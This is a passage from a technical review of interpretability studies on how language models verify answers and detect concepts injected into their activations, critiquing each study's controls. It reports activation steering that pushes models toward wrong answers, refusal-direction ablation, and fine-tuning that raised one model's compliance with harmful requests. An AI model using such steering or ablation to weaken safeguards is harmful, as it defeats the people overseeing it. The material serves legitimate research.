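A test with about 700 texts per condition would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in H from 90 to 85 per cent. Fewer might be enough, because both versions would judge the same texts. The restart count requires the larger sample of about 1,800 estimated earlier.

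However, a direct question may prompt the model to make a comparison that it doesn't make while writing. Tsui's results suggest that the wording matters too, since models correct an error far more readily when it appears in the user's message than in their own output. The experimenter should therefore also train a probe on the intact model's activations to distinguish matched from mismatched answers, and apply it unchanged to the ablated model. In the study by Boppana and colleagues, probes that read a single token performed near chance, while probes that combined information from many tokens worked well, so a multi-token probe would be the better choice.

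Researchers should apply the probe to layers above the ablation and train a second probe on the ablated model. If only the first probe failed, the network would still represent the mismatch, but in a different form. If both succeeded but restarts became rarer, the latents would more likely affect how the model uses the information. The ablated model could still have lost a comparison that normally leads to a restart, because a successful probe can't show that the network uses the decoded information.

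## Attention heads that check answers

To check an answer against a question, a network has to bring together information from two places in the text and compare it. Attention heads already make comparisons in their ordinary work. A head computes a query vector q_i at each position i, and a key vector k_j at every position j up to i. Leaving out a scaling constant, the share of its attention that goes from i to j is

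A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m)

where m runs over all positions up to i. The share is large if the key at j fits the query at i better than the other keys do. If a head's queries and keys both represent which token stands at a position, the head attends to earlier copies of the current token, and its attention pattern reveals whether there is one. The two most direct claims to have found checking components concern heads that seem to work in roughly this way.

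### Judging worked sums

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, studied how four small models judge solutions to simple word problems. The models were two 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, one of them specialized in mathematics, along with Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters). Each prompt states a problem (for example, someone has 5 apples and gets 8 more), gives a worked solution, and ends just before a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The solution states the total in both an equation and the final answer, so the researchers could falsify either or both.

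They paired each faulty solution with a correct one and counted a pair as right only if the model rejected the faulty solution and accepted the correct one.

| Model | "5 + 8 = 16", then 13 apples | "5 + 8 = 13", then 16 apples | "5 + 8 = 16", then 16 apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
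| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

The models did reasonably well or very well when the two totals differed, but badly when both were wrong in the same way. Three of the four models scored below 25 per cent on these matching errors, which is what random guessing would score, because they tended to accept the faulty solutions. Calling every solution valid would score 0 per cent.

### How the researchers found the circuits

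Activation patching from the faulty prompt into the correct one could measure how much each connection matters to the verdict. But Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 possible connections at each token position, so testing them one at a time would be very slow. Bertolazzi and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from gradients. If z is the activation that a connection carries, and P measures the model's preference between the two verdicts, then

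change in P ≈ (z_faulty − z_correct) · ∂P/∂z

with the gradient taken on the correct prompt. If the activation is a single number that goes from 2 to 5, and the gradient is 0.1, the estimated change is 0.3. The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass for the gradients. However, it assumes that the effect stays proportional to the change in activation. A connection can have a gradient near zero on the correct prompt and still matter once its activation has changed a lot.

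The researchers used only pairs that the model had judged correctly and in which one of the totals was wrong. For each of eight prompt templates, they ranked the connections by estimated effect, kept the top 100 and added 20 at a time until the circuit's faithfulness was between 99 and 101 per cent. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit reproduces. The target has an upper limit because a circuit that scores well above 100 per cent exaggerates the model's preference. Most of the circuits had 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1 per cent of the model's connections.

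The search ended when faithfulness reached about 100 per cent, so that score is not independent evidence that a circuit is right. Agreement between templates is more informative. For errors in the final answer, 53 connections occurred in all eight circuits of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and those 53 alone had almost perfect average faithfulness. For errors in the equation, the researchers kept 245 connections that occurred in at least five of the eight circuits.

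The two sets share 49 connections. On their own, these 49 had a faithfulness of 78.6 per cent for errors in the equation and 82.5 per cent for errors in the final answer. We would expect this overlap if the circuit detects only that two totals differ, not which one is wrong. In the mathematical Qwen model, the 20 shared connections had a faithfulness of only about 47 per cent.

A circuit that reproduces a model's correct judgements may not reproduce its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested a published circuit that agreed with its model on 99.34 per cent of the examples the model got right, but reproduced only 14.22 per cent of the model's 225 errors. Adding 63 more combinations of attention head and position raised the share of errors reproduced to 75.11 per cent, and lowered agreement on the correct examples by only 0.41 percentage points. The arithmetic circuits could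 have a similar gap, because the researchers selected them using only correct judgements.

### Heads that match digits

Most of the important connections in the arithmetic circuits were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer. To see what the attention heads there do, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged their attention patterns over 5,000 prompts of each kind. Qwen processes numbers one digit at a time, and every total in the experiment was between 10 and 19, so the first digit was always 1. Head 2 in layer 12 attended strongly from the 1 in the final answer to the 1 in the equation's total, whether or not the solution was correct. It attended strongly from the answer's second digit to the total's second digit only when the two were the same.

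The researchers call heads with this pattern consistency heads. They found some in every model, and also found heads that attend more strongly between numbers that differ. If the models rely on consistency heads to find errors, they should overlook "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", because both sentences give 16. This explains the last column of the table, where Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12.39 per cent of the pairs correctly. This result is better evidence than the faithfulness scores, because the models could easily have caught these errors, which would have refuted the idea.

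An attention pattern alone is weak evidence of what a head contributes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes earlier studies that changed attention patterns dramatically without changing the model's predictions. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore intervened on the heads. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with two matching wrong totals, but replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with those from solutions where only the equation was wrong and the second digits did not match. Patching the consistency heads this way significantly improved accuracy on the matching errors in all four models. As a control, the researchers patched an equal number of randomly chosen heads, and from the comparison they conclude that a few consistency heads can control the model's verdict.

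But the researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by 3.1 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and by up to 3.4 in the other models. In an intact network, a head's attention shares always add up to 1, but here they added up to more than 3. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the size of the heads' output. A useful control would copy patterns from another solution with matching totals and multiply them by the same factor. If the heads carry information about a mismatch, the verdict should then stay "valid".

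*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how much such controls can matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five attention heads impaired sums with clock times much more than it impaired other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activation over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. To test whether this head carried the operation that the prompt asked for, Quirke copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from a subtraction prompt instead. The head was evidently carrying something broader than the instruction to add.

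None of the heads that Quirke tested for such a transfer passed cleanly. They may still hold information that would transfer under a different intervention, since the positive controls worked only in restricted settings. For the consistency heads, a changed verdict doesn't show which property of the other prompt changed it.

The random heads are also a weak control. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, all six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, but the six random ones come from layers 1, 4, 9, 10, 11 and 27. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the effect is specific to the consistency heads or would follow from ablating other heads at the same depth. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used a stricter control in a study of how two models count items in a long prompt. Ablating the heads that look up the next item raised the failure rate of the final count by 100 percentage points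 in both models. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 36.7 points in one model and 56.7 in the other. The contrast was much clearer for the lookup itself, where the failure rate rose by 60 and 80 points when the chosen heads were ablated and by 10 and 6.7 points when the random ones were. Many kinds of damage may likewise impair a model's final verdict on an answer.

### Agreement without arithmetic

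The models accepted "5 + 8 = 16" even though they could add. When Bertolazzi and colleagues let them complete the equation, all four gave the right total every time. The researchers explain the failure by where in the network the models compute the sum and where they check it. They trained probes to read the correct total from the residual stream. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, which also contain most of the circuits that compute the sum. The consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, out of 28, so they work before the result is fully available.

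*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in written chains of reasoning. Probes that detect wrong intermediate results performed near chance until about layer 15 and reached 80 to 90 per cent in the final layers.

The order matters because information in a transformer never moves to a lower layer within a single forward pass. A head in layer 12 can read what lower layers have written at earlier tokens, but not what layer 22 has computed there. A result from layer 22 can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token, which then enters the network at the first layer. The model in this experiment could not write out the sum before giving its verdict.

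Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by building the missing connection. They took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the equation's total and added it to the stream in layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model has read "5 + 8 = 1" and is predicting the next digit, so the higher layers should represent the correct one, 3. The intervention puts this 3 at the same position as the written 6, early enough for the middle layers to use both.

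Accuracy on matching errors in Qwen-2.5-1.5B rose by around 81 per cent, which must mean percentage points, since it began at about 12 per cent and the researchers say the change effectively closed the gap. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall much. Two of the other models also improved greatly, but Llama only modestly.

So the model can use a correct sum to judge a solution if the sum arrives early enough. But we don't know whether the consistency heads used it, because the researchers didn't disable them during this experiment. Taking a vector from layer 22 and adding it at layer 1 also creates a very unusual residual stream. To test whether the model compares the added digit with the written one, researchers could add a vector that represents a wrong digit to a correct solution. If the model does compare them, it should reject the solution.

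The difference between layers also doesn't fully explain the results. Probes had moderate success in the middle layers of two models, Phi-3-Mini and the mathematical Qwen model. Phi-3-Mini caught the most matching errors, as the explanation predicts, but the Qwen model caught the fewest.

### Verdicts in a number game

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined a model that checks its own attempts, whereas the models in the arithmetic study judged a solution supplied in the prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Following the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, they gave the model one reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format.

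Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the trained model tries one combination after another. It writes that 40 + 14 − 20 is 34 and adds "(not 28)". When it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 = 28, it adds "(this works)". Training had made its output so uniform that the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear, at the word "this" or "not".

This is a full consistency check, but an unusually easy one because the prompt contains the right number. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification. They did not study prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge.

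They searched for the responsible components from both ends of the network. Starting from the output, they trained linear probes to distinguish states in which the model had found a solution from those in which it had not. After the first few layers, the probes' accuracy was usually above 90 per cent. Adding a probe's direction to the residual stream could make the model mark 52 as a solution when the target was 46.

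The researchers then looked for the parts of the MLPs that write along these directions. The output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons,

MLP(x) = Σ_j m_j v_j

where m_j is the activation of neuron j on this input, and v_j is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. In each layer, they picked the 50 vectors closest to the "solved" direction and the 50 closest to the "unsolved" direction. Many of those in the second half of the network correspond to recognizable words, such as "correctly" and "yes" in the first group and Chinese words for "failed" or "not enough" in the second.

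Setting the activations of the "solved" neurons to zero made "this" less probable, but "this" remained the model's first choice on average. Zeroing the "unsolved" neurons as well had a larger effect, even though they are inactive when the model has found a solution. They still matter because inactive neurons in this model have slightly negative activations instead of zero. If a neuron's vector means "failed", an activation of −0.1 adds a small amount of the opposite vector, which often means success. Zeroing the inactive neurons therefore removes support for the verdict "this works".

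### The three heads in layer 17

Lee and colleagues started from the input, reasoning that the model must look up the target number to compare it with an attempt. They selected every attention head that gave at least 10 per cent of its attention to the target when the model had reached the correct result. This yielded 33 of the model's 576 heads, nearly all of them in layer 22 or below. The researchers call them previous-token heads, meaning heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. Elsewhere, the term usually refers to heads that attend to the token immediately before.

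To connect the two searches, they used the weights to calculate how strongly each head's output would activate the "solved" neurons. They ranked the heads by this score and removed them one after another until the model no longer confirmed correct solutions. Removing three heads, all in layer 17, was enough.

The ablation set a head's output weights to zero whenever the model was about to give a verdict. The test used 300 problems that the intact model had solved and confirmed. With either the 33 heads or just the three removed, the model rejected its correct solutions almost every time and kept searching. Removing the three heads also made the "solved" neurons much less active, and their activations often fell to zero or below. This is evidence that the heads and the neurons are connected.

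For comparison, the researchers removed five random sets of 33 heads and five random sets of three. The comparison favours the chosen heads, because the researchers had added heads to the chosen set until it worked and did no such search for the random sets. It would be fairer to remove heads from the same layers in random order and count how many it takes to stop the model from confirming solutions.

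The test also contained only problems the model had solved. Most attempts in this game fail, so a model that had lost access to the target might well write "not" every time. A model with an intact comparison and a strong general bias toward "not" would do the same. Comparing the scores of "this" and "not" after correct and incorrect attempts would distinguish the two. If the comparison is intact, the score of "this" relative to "not" should be higher after correct attempts than after incorrect ones, even if "not" always scores higher.

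Other sets of heads also disable verification. Lee and colleagues tried other settings and ways of ranking the heads, and list seven sets that work, each with between 3 and 17 heads. Head 14 of layer 17 is in all seven, which makes it the strongest candidate, while heads 10 and 11 are each missing from one. The researchers say they have found a critical component, not a full circuit.

### Before the training and in a general model

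Lee and colleagues repeated the ablations on the original Qwen2.5-3B, using five worked examples in the prompt to teach it the format. Removing the 33 heads again disrupted nearly all the verdicts, including partial disruptions in which the model first rejects a correct solution but then says it has found one. Removing only the three heads was less effective. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads, which resembles Ward and colleagues' finding about backtracking.

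The result was much less localized in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model not specialized in this game. Because the prompt was longer, the researchers lowered the attention threshold to 5 per cent, which selected 552 of the model's 1,920 heads. They then reduced these to 351, or 18 per cent of the total. Even then, most of the successes were partial. In one case, the model rejected a correct solution and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." With a threshold of 10 per cent, the ablation succeeded fully in only 0.4 per cent of cases and partly in 25 per cent.

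The "Wait" in this example is a self-correction after an ablation. Lee and colleagues take such cases as a hint that the model has a larger verification circuit. They may be right, but by their description, they turned the heads off only when a verdict was due. The heads were working again a few tokens later, so they could have produced the correction themselves. Keeping them off until the end of the response would show whether the model can correct itself without them.

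### How far up the ladder

The two studies support different claims about their heads:

| Claim | Consistency heads | CountDown heads |
|---|---|---|
| They contribute to the verdict | Yes, unless the enlarged attention explains the effect | Yes |
| The verdict needs them | Not tested by removal | Nearly always, in the specialized model |
| They suffice to change it | Yes, for one kind of error | Not tested |
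| They do little else | Not tested | Not tested |
| They compute the comparison | Supported for matching digits | Plausible, but they may only supply the target |

Patching with a chosen input supports stronger conclusions than deletion does. When Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the pattern for two matching totals with a pattern for two different totals, the verdict changed in the direction the hypothesis predicts. Deleting the CountDown heads shows only that the model depends on something they provide. That could be the result of the comparison, or it could be the target number, which other components then compare with the attempt.

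An interchange test could distinguish these possibilities. Suppose the model has just reached its target of 28. The experimenter replaces the outputs of the three heads with those from another run, in which the model reached its target of 34. If the heads carry the verdict, the model should still write "this", since both attempts were correct. If they carry the target, it should write "not", because 28 does not match 34.

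Neither study shows that its heads are dedicated to checking. Heads that attend to earlier copies of a token are useful whenever a text repeats something. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers had already studied previous-token heads as part of induction, the continuation of repeated sequences. The consistency heads' behaviour also suggests a general role. They attend strongly between the two 1s even in a faulty solution, as a head that matches copies of a token would, and later components combine the evidence from the two digits. A simple test of whether the heads do other work would be to remove them and ask the model to copy a telephone number or continue a repeated list.

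Both tasks also differ from the explicit restarts in the Llama experiment because neither requires the model to interrupt itself. In one, the prompt asks for a verdict, and in the other, the model gives a verdict after every attempt. And the answer about body positions didn't contain a wrong copy of anything in the question about probability. Heads that match tokens could detect that words from the question were missing, but detecting that an answer is off topic would normally require comparing meanings.

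### Error signals in larger models

Bertolazzi and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models. Later studies of larger models have mostly examined where a network represents errors, and several have found more components that carry this information than components that use it. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (2025) used probes to find "cognitive heads", whose activations distinguish verification and backtracking from straightforward reasoning. This correlation does not show that the heads cause either behavior. *COMPASS* (2026) found that many attention heads carry a signal about whether an answer is correct, but changing that signal alters the answer for only a few heads.

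Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical problems. In Qwen2.5-3B, their probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a right one about 95 per cent of the time. After only the first step of reasoning, the figure was 79 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for a classifier that saw only the text. Yet subtracting the error direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in the main steering test. Replacing the 3B model's activations with an equal mix of its own and those from a correct solution reduced its accuracy from 65 per cent to zero.

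Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but their experiments don't quite show this. An intervention that makes the output incoherent is weak evidence of what the network normally does with the signal. In a separate test on the 7B model, subtracting the error direction raised accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent, though these figures are consistent with a sample as small as 15 problems, in which case the model would have solved only two more. More importantly, the researchers tested whether the signal could repair a solution. A signal that can't do so could still determine whether the model calls the solution wrong.

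In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Token matching can't explain why it accepted correct answers more often, because the prompt doesn't contain a second copy of the right answer.

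A probe could predict the model's verdict very accurately from the line break directly after the answer. The line break comes before the request to verify, and a transformer cannot use later tokens when processing earlier ones, so the model had already evaluated the answer before the request. To test whether the verdict depends on this information, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced d′ (a measure of how well the model tells right answers from wrong ones) from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original layer 30 activation at the line break raised d′ back to 0.89.

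Kumaran and colleagues cite the consistency heads, but they located the signal by token position and did not identify the heads that produce it. They also found that the line break and the last token of the answer carried redundant information. Ablating the line break alone had no noticeable effect in any layer. In layer 27, ablating only the last token of the answer left d′ at 0.82, while ablating both lowered it to 0.31.

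## Circuits that detect an injected concept

In the prefilled runs without steering, off-topic text alone was enough to make Llama-3.3-70B restart an answer. These runs don't show whether a language model can also detect a disturbance in its own activations when the text contains no sign of one.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) directly tests whether models can detect an injected concept. The experimenter tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, adds a concept's direction to the residual stream, and asks whether the model notices anything. In one trial, when the direction represented text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting. Without an injection, it reported nothing. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and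 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time.

Injecting a concept is ordinary activation steering, but detecting the injection differs from restarting an answer. The experimenter explicitly asks the model whether a concept has been injected, whereas Llama breaks off its answers without being asked. The correct reply also depends on the model's internal state, not on the quality of any text, so a model that wrote flawlessly during an injection should still say yes.

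Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, would change with the internal state, could not have been inferred from the model's own earlier output, and rests on an internal representation *of* that state. If an injection pushes a model toward the word "love", the model may answer "I am thinking about love" without such a representation, because it began a natural reply and the injection supplied the last word. A "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought is harder to explain this way, because "yes" is not the injected concept. Lindsey regards this as indirect evidence of such a representation, but did not look for the mechanism.

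### From the injected vector to "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for that mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. For each of 500 concepts, they recorded the residual stream at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then added four times this difference at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

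The model said yes in 38.2 per cent of trials with an injection and in none without, but detection varied widely by concept. It detected 55 concepts at least 90 per cent of the time and 63 concepts never. When the researchers injected "mirrors", the model denied noticing anything and then began to discuss the limits of self-perception, so the injection had influenced the text without the model reporting it. The absence of false alarms depended partly on the prompt. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10 in the prompt, and found that calling one "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples.

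To find the components involved, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent. Replacing the output of any single attention layer had little effect. The researchers then used transcoders to divide the MLPs' computation into features. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what an MLP computes instead of reconstructing a single activation.

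Two groups of features stood out, gates and evidence carriers. Gates are features in layers 45 to 61 that raise the score of "No". The most important gate is active when there is no injection and becomes inactive as the injected vector gets stronger, whether the experimenters add the vector or subtract it. Evidence carriers are mostly in the layers just after the injection and become more active as the vector gets stronger. Some are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

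In the proposed circuit, the vector for granite enters at layer 37 and activates features for geology, along with some general ones. Each of these carrier features writes a little into the residual stream that reduces the input to the gate in layer 45. Together they lower the gate's activation, which removes support for "No", so the model answers "Yes". A different concept activates different carriers, but they act on the same gates.

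### Why the two ablations should differ

A toy version makes the logic easier to see. Let c be the total activity of the carriers, g the activity of the gate, and s the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No":

g = max(0, 5 − c) and s = 3 − g

Suppose c is 0 without an injection and 4 with one. The model outputs "no" without the injection (s = −2) and "yes" with it (s = +2).

| Change to the toy network | s without injection | s with injection |
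|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +2 |
| Carriers set to zero | −2 | −2 |
| Gate set to zero | +3 | +3 |
| Gate held at its uninjected value | −2 | −2 |

Deleting the carriers makes the model miss every injection, while deleting the gate makes it report injections that never happened. Predicting both effects is more demanding than predicting a fall in one rate. General damage, lost vocabulary or shorter answers can all make a behaviour rarer, but they give no reason to expect that turning down one part makes it rarer and turning down another makes it more common. The restart experiment allowed a similar test, and the prediction failed because removing the latents that were more active on on-topic text also made restarts rarer.

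The last row of the toy table matters because Macar and colleagues use "ablation" in an unusual sense. They did not set features to zero but returned them to the values they have without an injection. For a gate, that usually means turning it back *up*. Both of their ablations should therefore lower detection, and both did. The opposite signs appear once we sort the interventions by the direction in which they moved the features:

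| Features | Usual direction of the change | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, in runs with an injection | Up, to uninjected values | 39.5% → 10.1% |
| Gates, in runs without one | Down, to injected values | 0% → at most 25.1% |
| Carriers, in runs with an injection | Down, to uninjected values | 38.6% → 13.8% |
| Carriers, in runs without one | Up, to injected values | 0% → about 10.5% |

All four results have the predicted sign. For the gates, this is partly because the researchers chose features that promote "No", which can be expected to produce more "No" when turned up. But selection alone did not guarantee the result, because changing 200 features chosen by the same measure for promoting "Yes" had almost no effect.

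The evidence for the carriers is weaker. The researchers changed the features in steps, from the highest-ranked down. Changing fewer than 200 gates produced the whole fall to 10.1 per cent, whereas the fall to 13.8 per cent required changing 441,000 carriers, about 7 per cent of all the transcoder features in the layers above the injection. Returning that many features to their uninjected values removes much of the injected concept, so the loss of detection is unsurprising.

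A closer test measured the main gate's activity directly. For six concepts, returning all the gate's carriers to their uninjected values raised its activity from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, and returning only the top 5 per cent had a substantial effect. Turning off another group of features, which normally excite the gate, lowered its activity. Features with little estimated influence on the gate had almost no effect. The opposite effects of the two groups are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had sorted features into the groups by whether ablating them raised or lowered the gate's activity. The gate's activity is also a poor predictor of which concepts the model will detect. Its correlation with a concept's detection rate is −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation.

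Gemma seems to detect injections with machinery for denying things and for representing subjects, rather than with parts dedicated to detection. In ordinary text, the main gate responds most strongly just before an emphatic "no", as in "I can never say no to him" or in a list of questions and answers. The carrier for geology presumably helps the model write about rocks.

### What training adds

Before its later training, when Gemma had only learned to predict text, it could not distinguish trials with an injected concept from trials without one. This base model claimed to detect an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42.3 per cent of trials without. The main gate's characteristic response, high without an injection and low with one in either direction, was much weaker in the base model.

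Macar and colleagues could locate the change in OLMo-3.1-32B because its developers have published copies from each stage of training. The change came with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. To find out which part of DPO caused it, the researchers retrained the copy from the stage before DPO in several ways on 5,000 examples.

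| Training of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detection rate minus false alarms (points) |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | −11.5 |
| Developers' own DPO | +9.8 |
| DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| Same, with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 |
| Same, with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitation of the preferred answers only | −13.5 |

The ability evidently depends on the contrast between better and worse answers, and no particular subject in the data was necessary. (The negative values may arise because strong injections cause incoherent replies, which the judge counts as failures to detect.) None of this training was about injected thoughts. It is unknown why preferences between ordinary answers produce the ability, and the explanation may differ between models. DPO on Gemma's base model gained at most 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for the finished version.

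Later training also seems to hold the ability back. Gemma detected 10.8 per cent of injections at half the usual strength. Removing the direction in its activations that mediates refusals raised this to 63.8 per cent, and raised false alarms from zero to 7.3 per cent. Both changes could occur simply because the model became more willing to say yes. If the true rate of false alarms was originally about one in a thousand, d′, which measures how well the model tells trials with an injection from trials without one, was about 1.8 both before and after.

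### Reporting whether and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues studied the model's attention heads rather than using transcoders, which only approximate a model. They also replaced the yes-or-no question with a prompt that lists ten labelled words. The experimenter injects a concept at one of the words or nowhere, and the model must give that word's label or answer "none". The researchers read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model could not infer it from text it had already written.

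Zou and colleagues looked for heads by activation patching at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers, a search algorithm selected the 32 heads that together did most to switch the answer between "none" and a position. They call these gate heads, which are different from the gates in the earlier study. In a later layer, they found one or two router heads that help determine which position the model names. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 per cent.

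The division between gate heads and router heads let the researchers test whether the model's report directly translates the disturbance into a label. If it does, supplying the location should be enough to produce the answer. They took runs with an injection, returned the gate heads to their uninjected outputs, and kept supplying the router heads with outputs from an injected run.

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
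|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right position | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| "None" without an injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |
| "None" with an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, gate heads restored | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Same, but router heads still get the location | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |

With the gate heads restored, the models mostly answered "none" even though the location was available to them. This rules out a single route from disturbance to label. It is less clear whether this shows that the models represent their own state, because two separate direct translations, one for "something is here" and one for "it is at word six", would give the same result. Zou and colleagues also describe their evidence on this condition as indirect.

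The researchers first screened a large vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that worked best, so the reported accuracies apply to favourable cases. They also injected very early, after the first layer in Llama and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen, at three to six times the length of the original activation. An injection so close to the input might have the same effect as swapping in a strange word. To check this, they replaced the word with the concept's name, without any injection, and the models located the change at most 11 per cent of the time. But an ordinary word is a much milder disturbance than a vector several times normal size, so the check only partly rules out this explanation.

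The two studies also seem to disagree about attention, since no single head or layer mattered much in the larger Gemma model. Differences between the tasks may explain this. In the newer study, the disturbance is at an earlier word, and only attention can carry it to the position where the model answers. Zou and colleagues also changed 32 heads at once, which made backup components less likely to hide the effect.

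### A bias toward yes, or a general alarm

Several critics doubt that such reports show any access to internal states. One objection is that an injection may simply make the model more likely to answer "yes". Macar and colleagues report that Godet tested Mistral-22B and found that injections raised the score of "Yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts. Zou and colleagues report that Hahami and co-authors found something similar for questions about whether something changed.

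A false-alarm rate of zero doesn't answer this objection. Trials without an injection can't reveal a bias that the injection itself causes.

Macar and colleagues give stronger evidence that a single linear bias toward "yes" can't fully explain detection. If one fixed direction w pushed the model toward "yes", injecting a vector v would change the score by w·v and injecting its opposite would change it by −w·v, so at most one of them could cause a detection. They subtracted one well-detected concept vector from another and injected the result in both directions. In 23.3 per cent of 1,000 such pairs, both directions made the model report an injection.

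But the proposed mechanism suggests a bias that would pass this test. The main gate supports emphatic "no" answers in general and turns off under strong injection in either direction. If it also supports "no" when someone asks whether 1+1=3, an injection should weaken that answer too. Recording the gate's activity while the model answers unrelated questions under injection would show whether this happens and whether the gate is specifically related to introspection.

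Success on tasks without a yes-or-no answer is harder to explain by a general tendency to agree. Godet later found above-chance detection in one such task, and the ten-word task requires a location, which that tendency could not supply. Hahami and co-authors likewise found that performance persisted when the model had to choose among ten sentences.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that models respond to injections but, according to Zou and colleagues, think a general anomaly detector could explain the behaviour, and ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. Zou and colleagues reply that random vectors of the same length, injected at the same place, produced about as many reports as no injection. In Qwen the rates were 3.4 per cent with random vectors and 3.3 per cent without injection, and in the other two models random vectors produced slightly fewer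 reports. A detector that responded to any large deviation should have responded to the random vectors too.

This rules out the simplest kind of detector, one that responds equally to any injected vector. But the comparison favors the concepts, because they were selected for being easy to detect and the random vectors weren't. A general detector could also miss random vectors if it monitors only directions that the network normally uses. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Zou and colleagues accept that anomaly detection may be the first stage of introspection. For a study of consistency checks, the label matters less than whether the signal has any effect when nobody asks for a report.

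### Detection without resistance

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect injections and then tested whether this helped them resist steering. They fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate rose from 7.9 to 95.5 per cent, with no false alarms, and it named the concept in 71.2 per cent of cases. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3 per cent.

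The trained detector also generalized poorly. It detected vectors from methods that produced nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but missed nearly all vectors that pointed in other directions. It correctly did not report random noise in 94 per cent of cases, but its training had included noise as an example of what not to report.

In the resistance test, the researchers steered five of the models toward a particular wrong answer to factual questions. All five gave that answer more often after the detection training. The increase ranged from 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points and was largest in Gemma 2 9B, which rose from 14.1 to 39.6 per cent. One reason is that strong steering had made the original models produce gibberish, which doesn't count as the wrong answer, while the trained models stayed fluent. The fine-tuning also did damage that didn't depend on steering. Without any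 steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1 per cent. Showing that learning to detect steering makes a model easier to steer would require a control group fine-tuned for just as long on something else. The results do show that a model can report an injection very reliably and still follow it.

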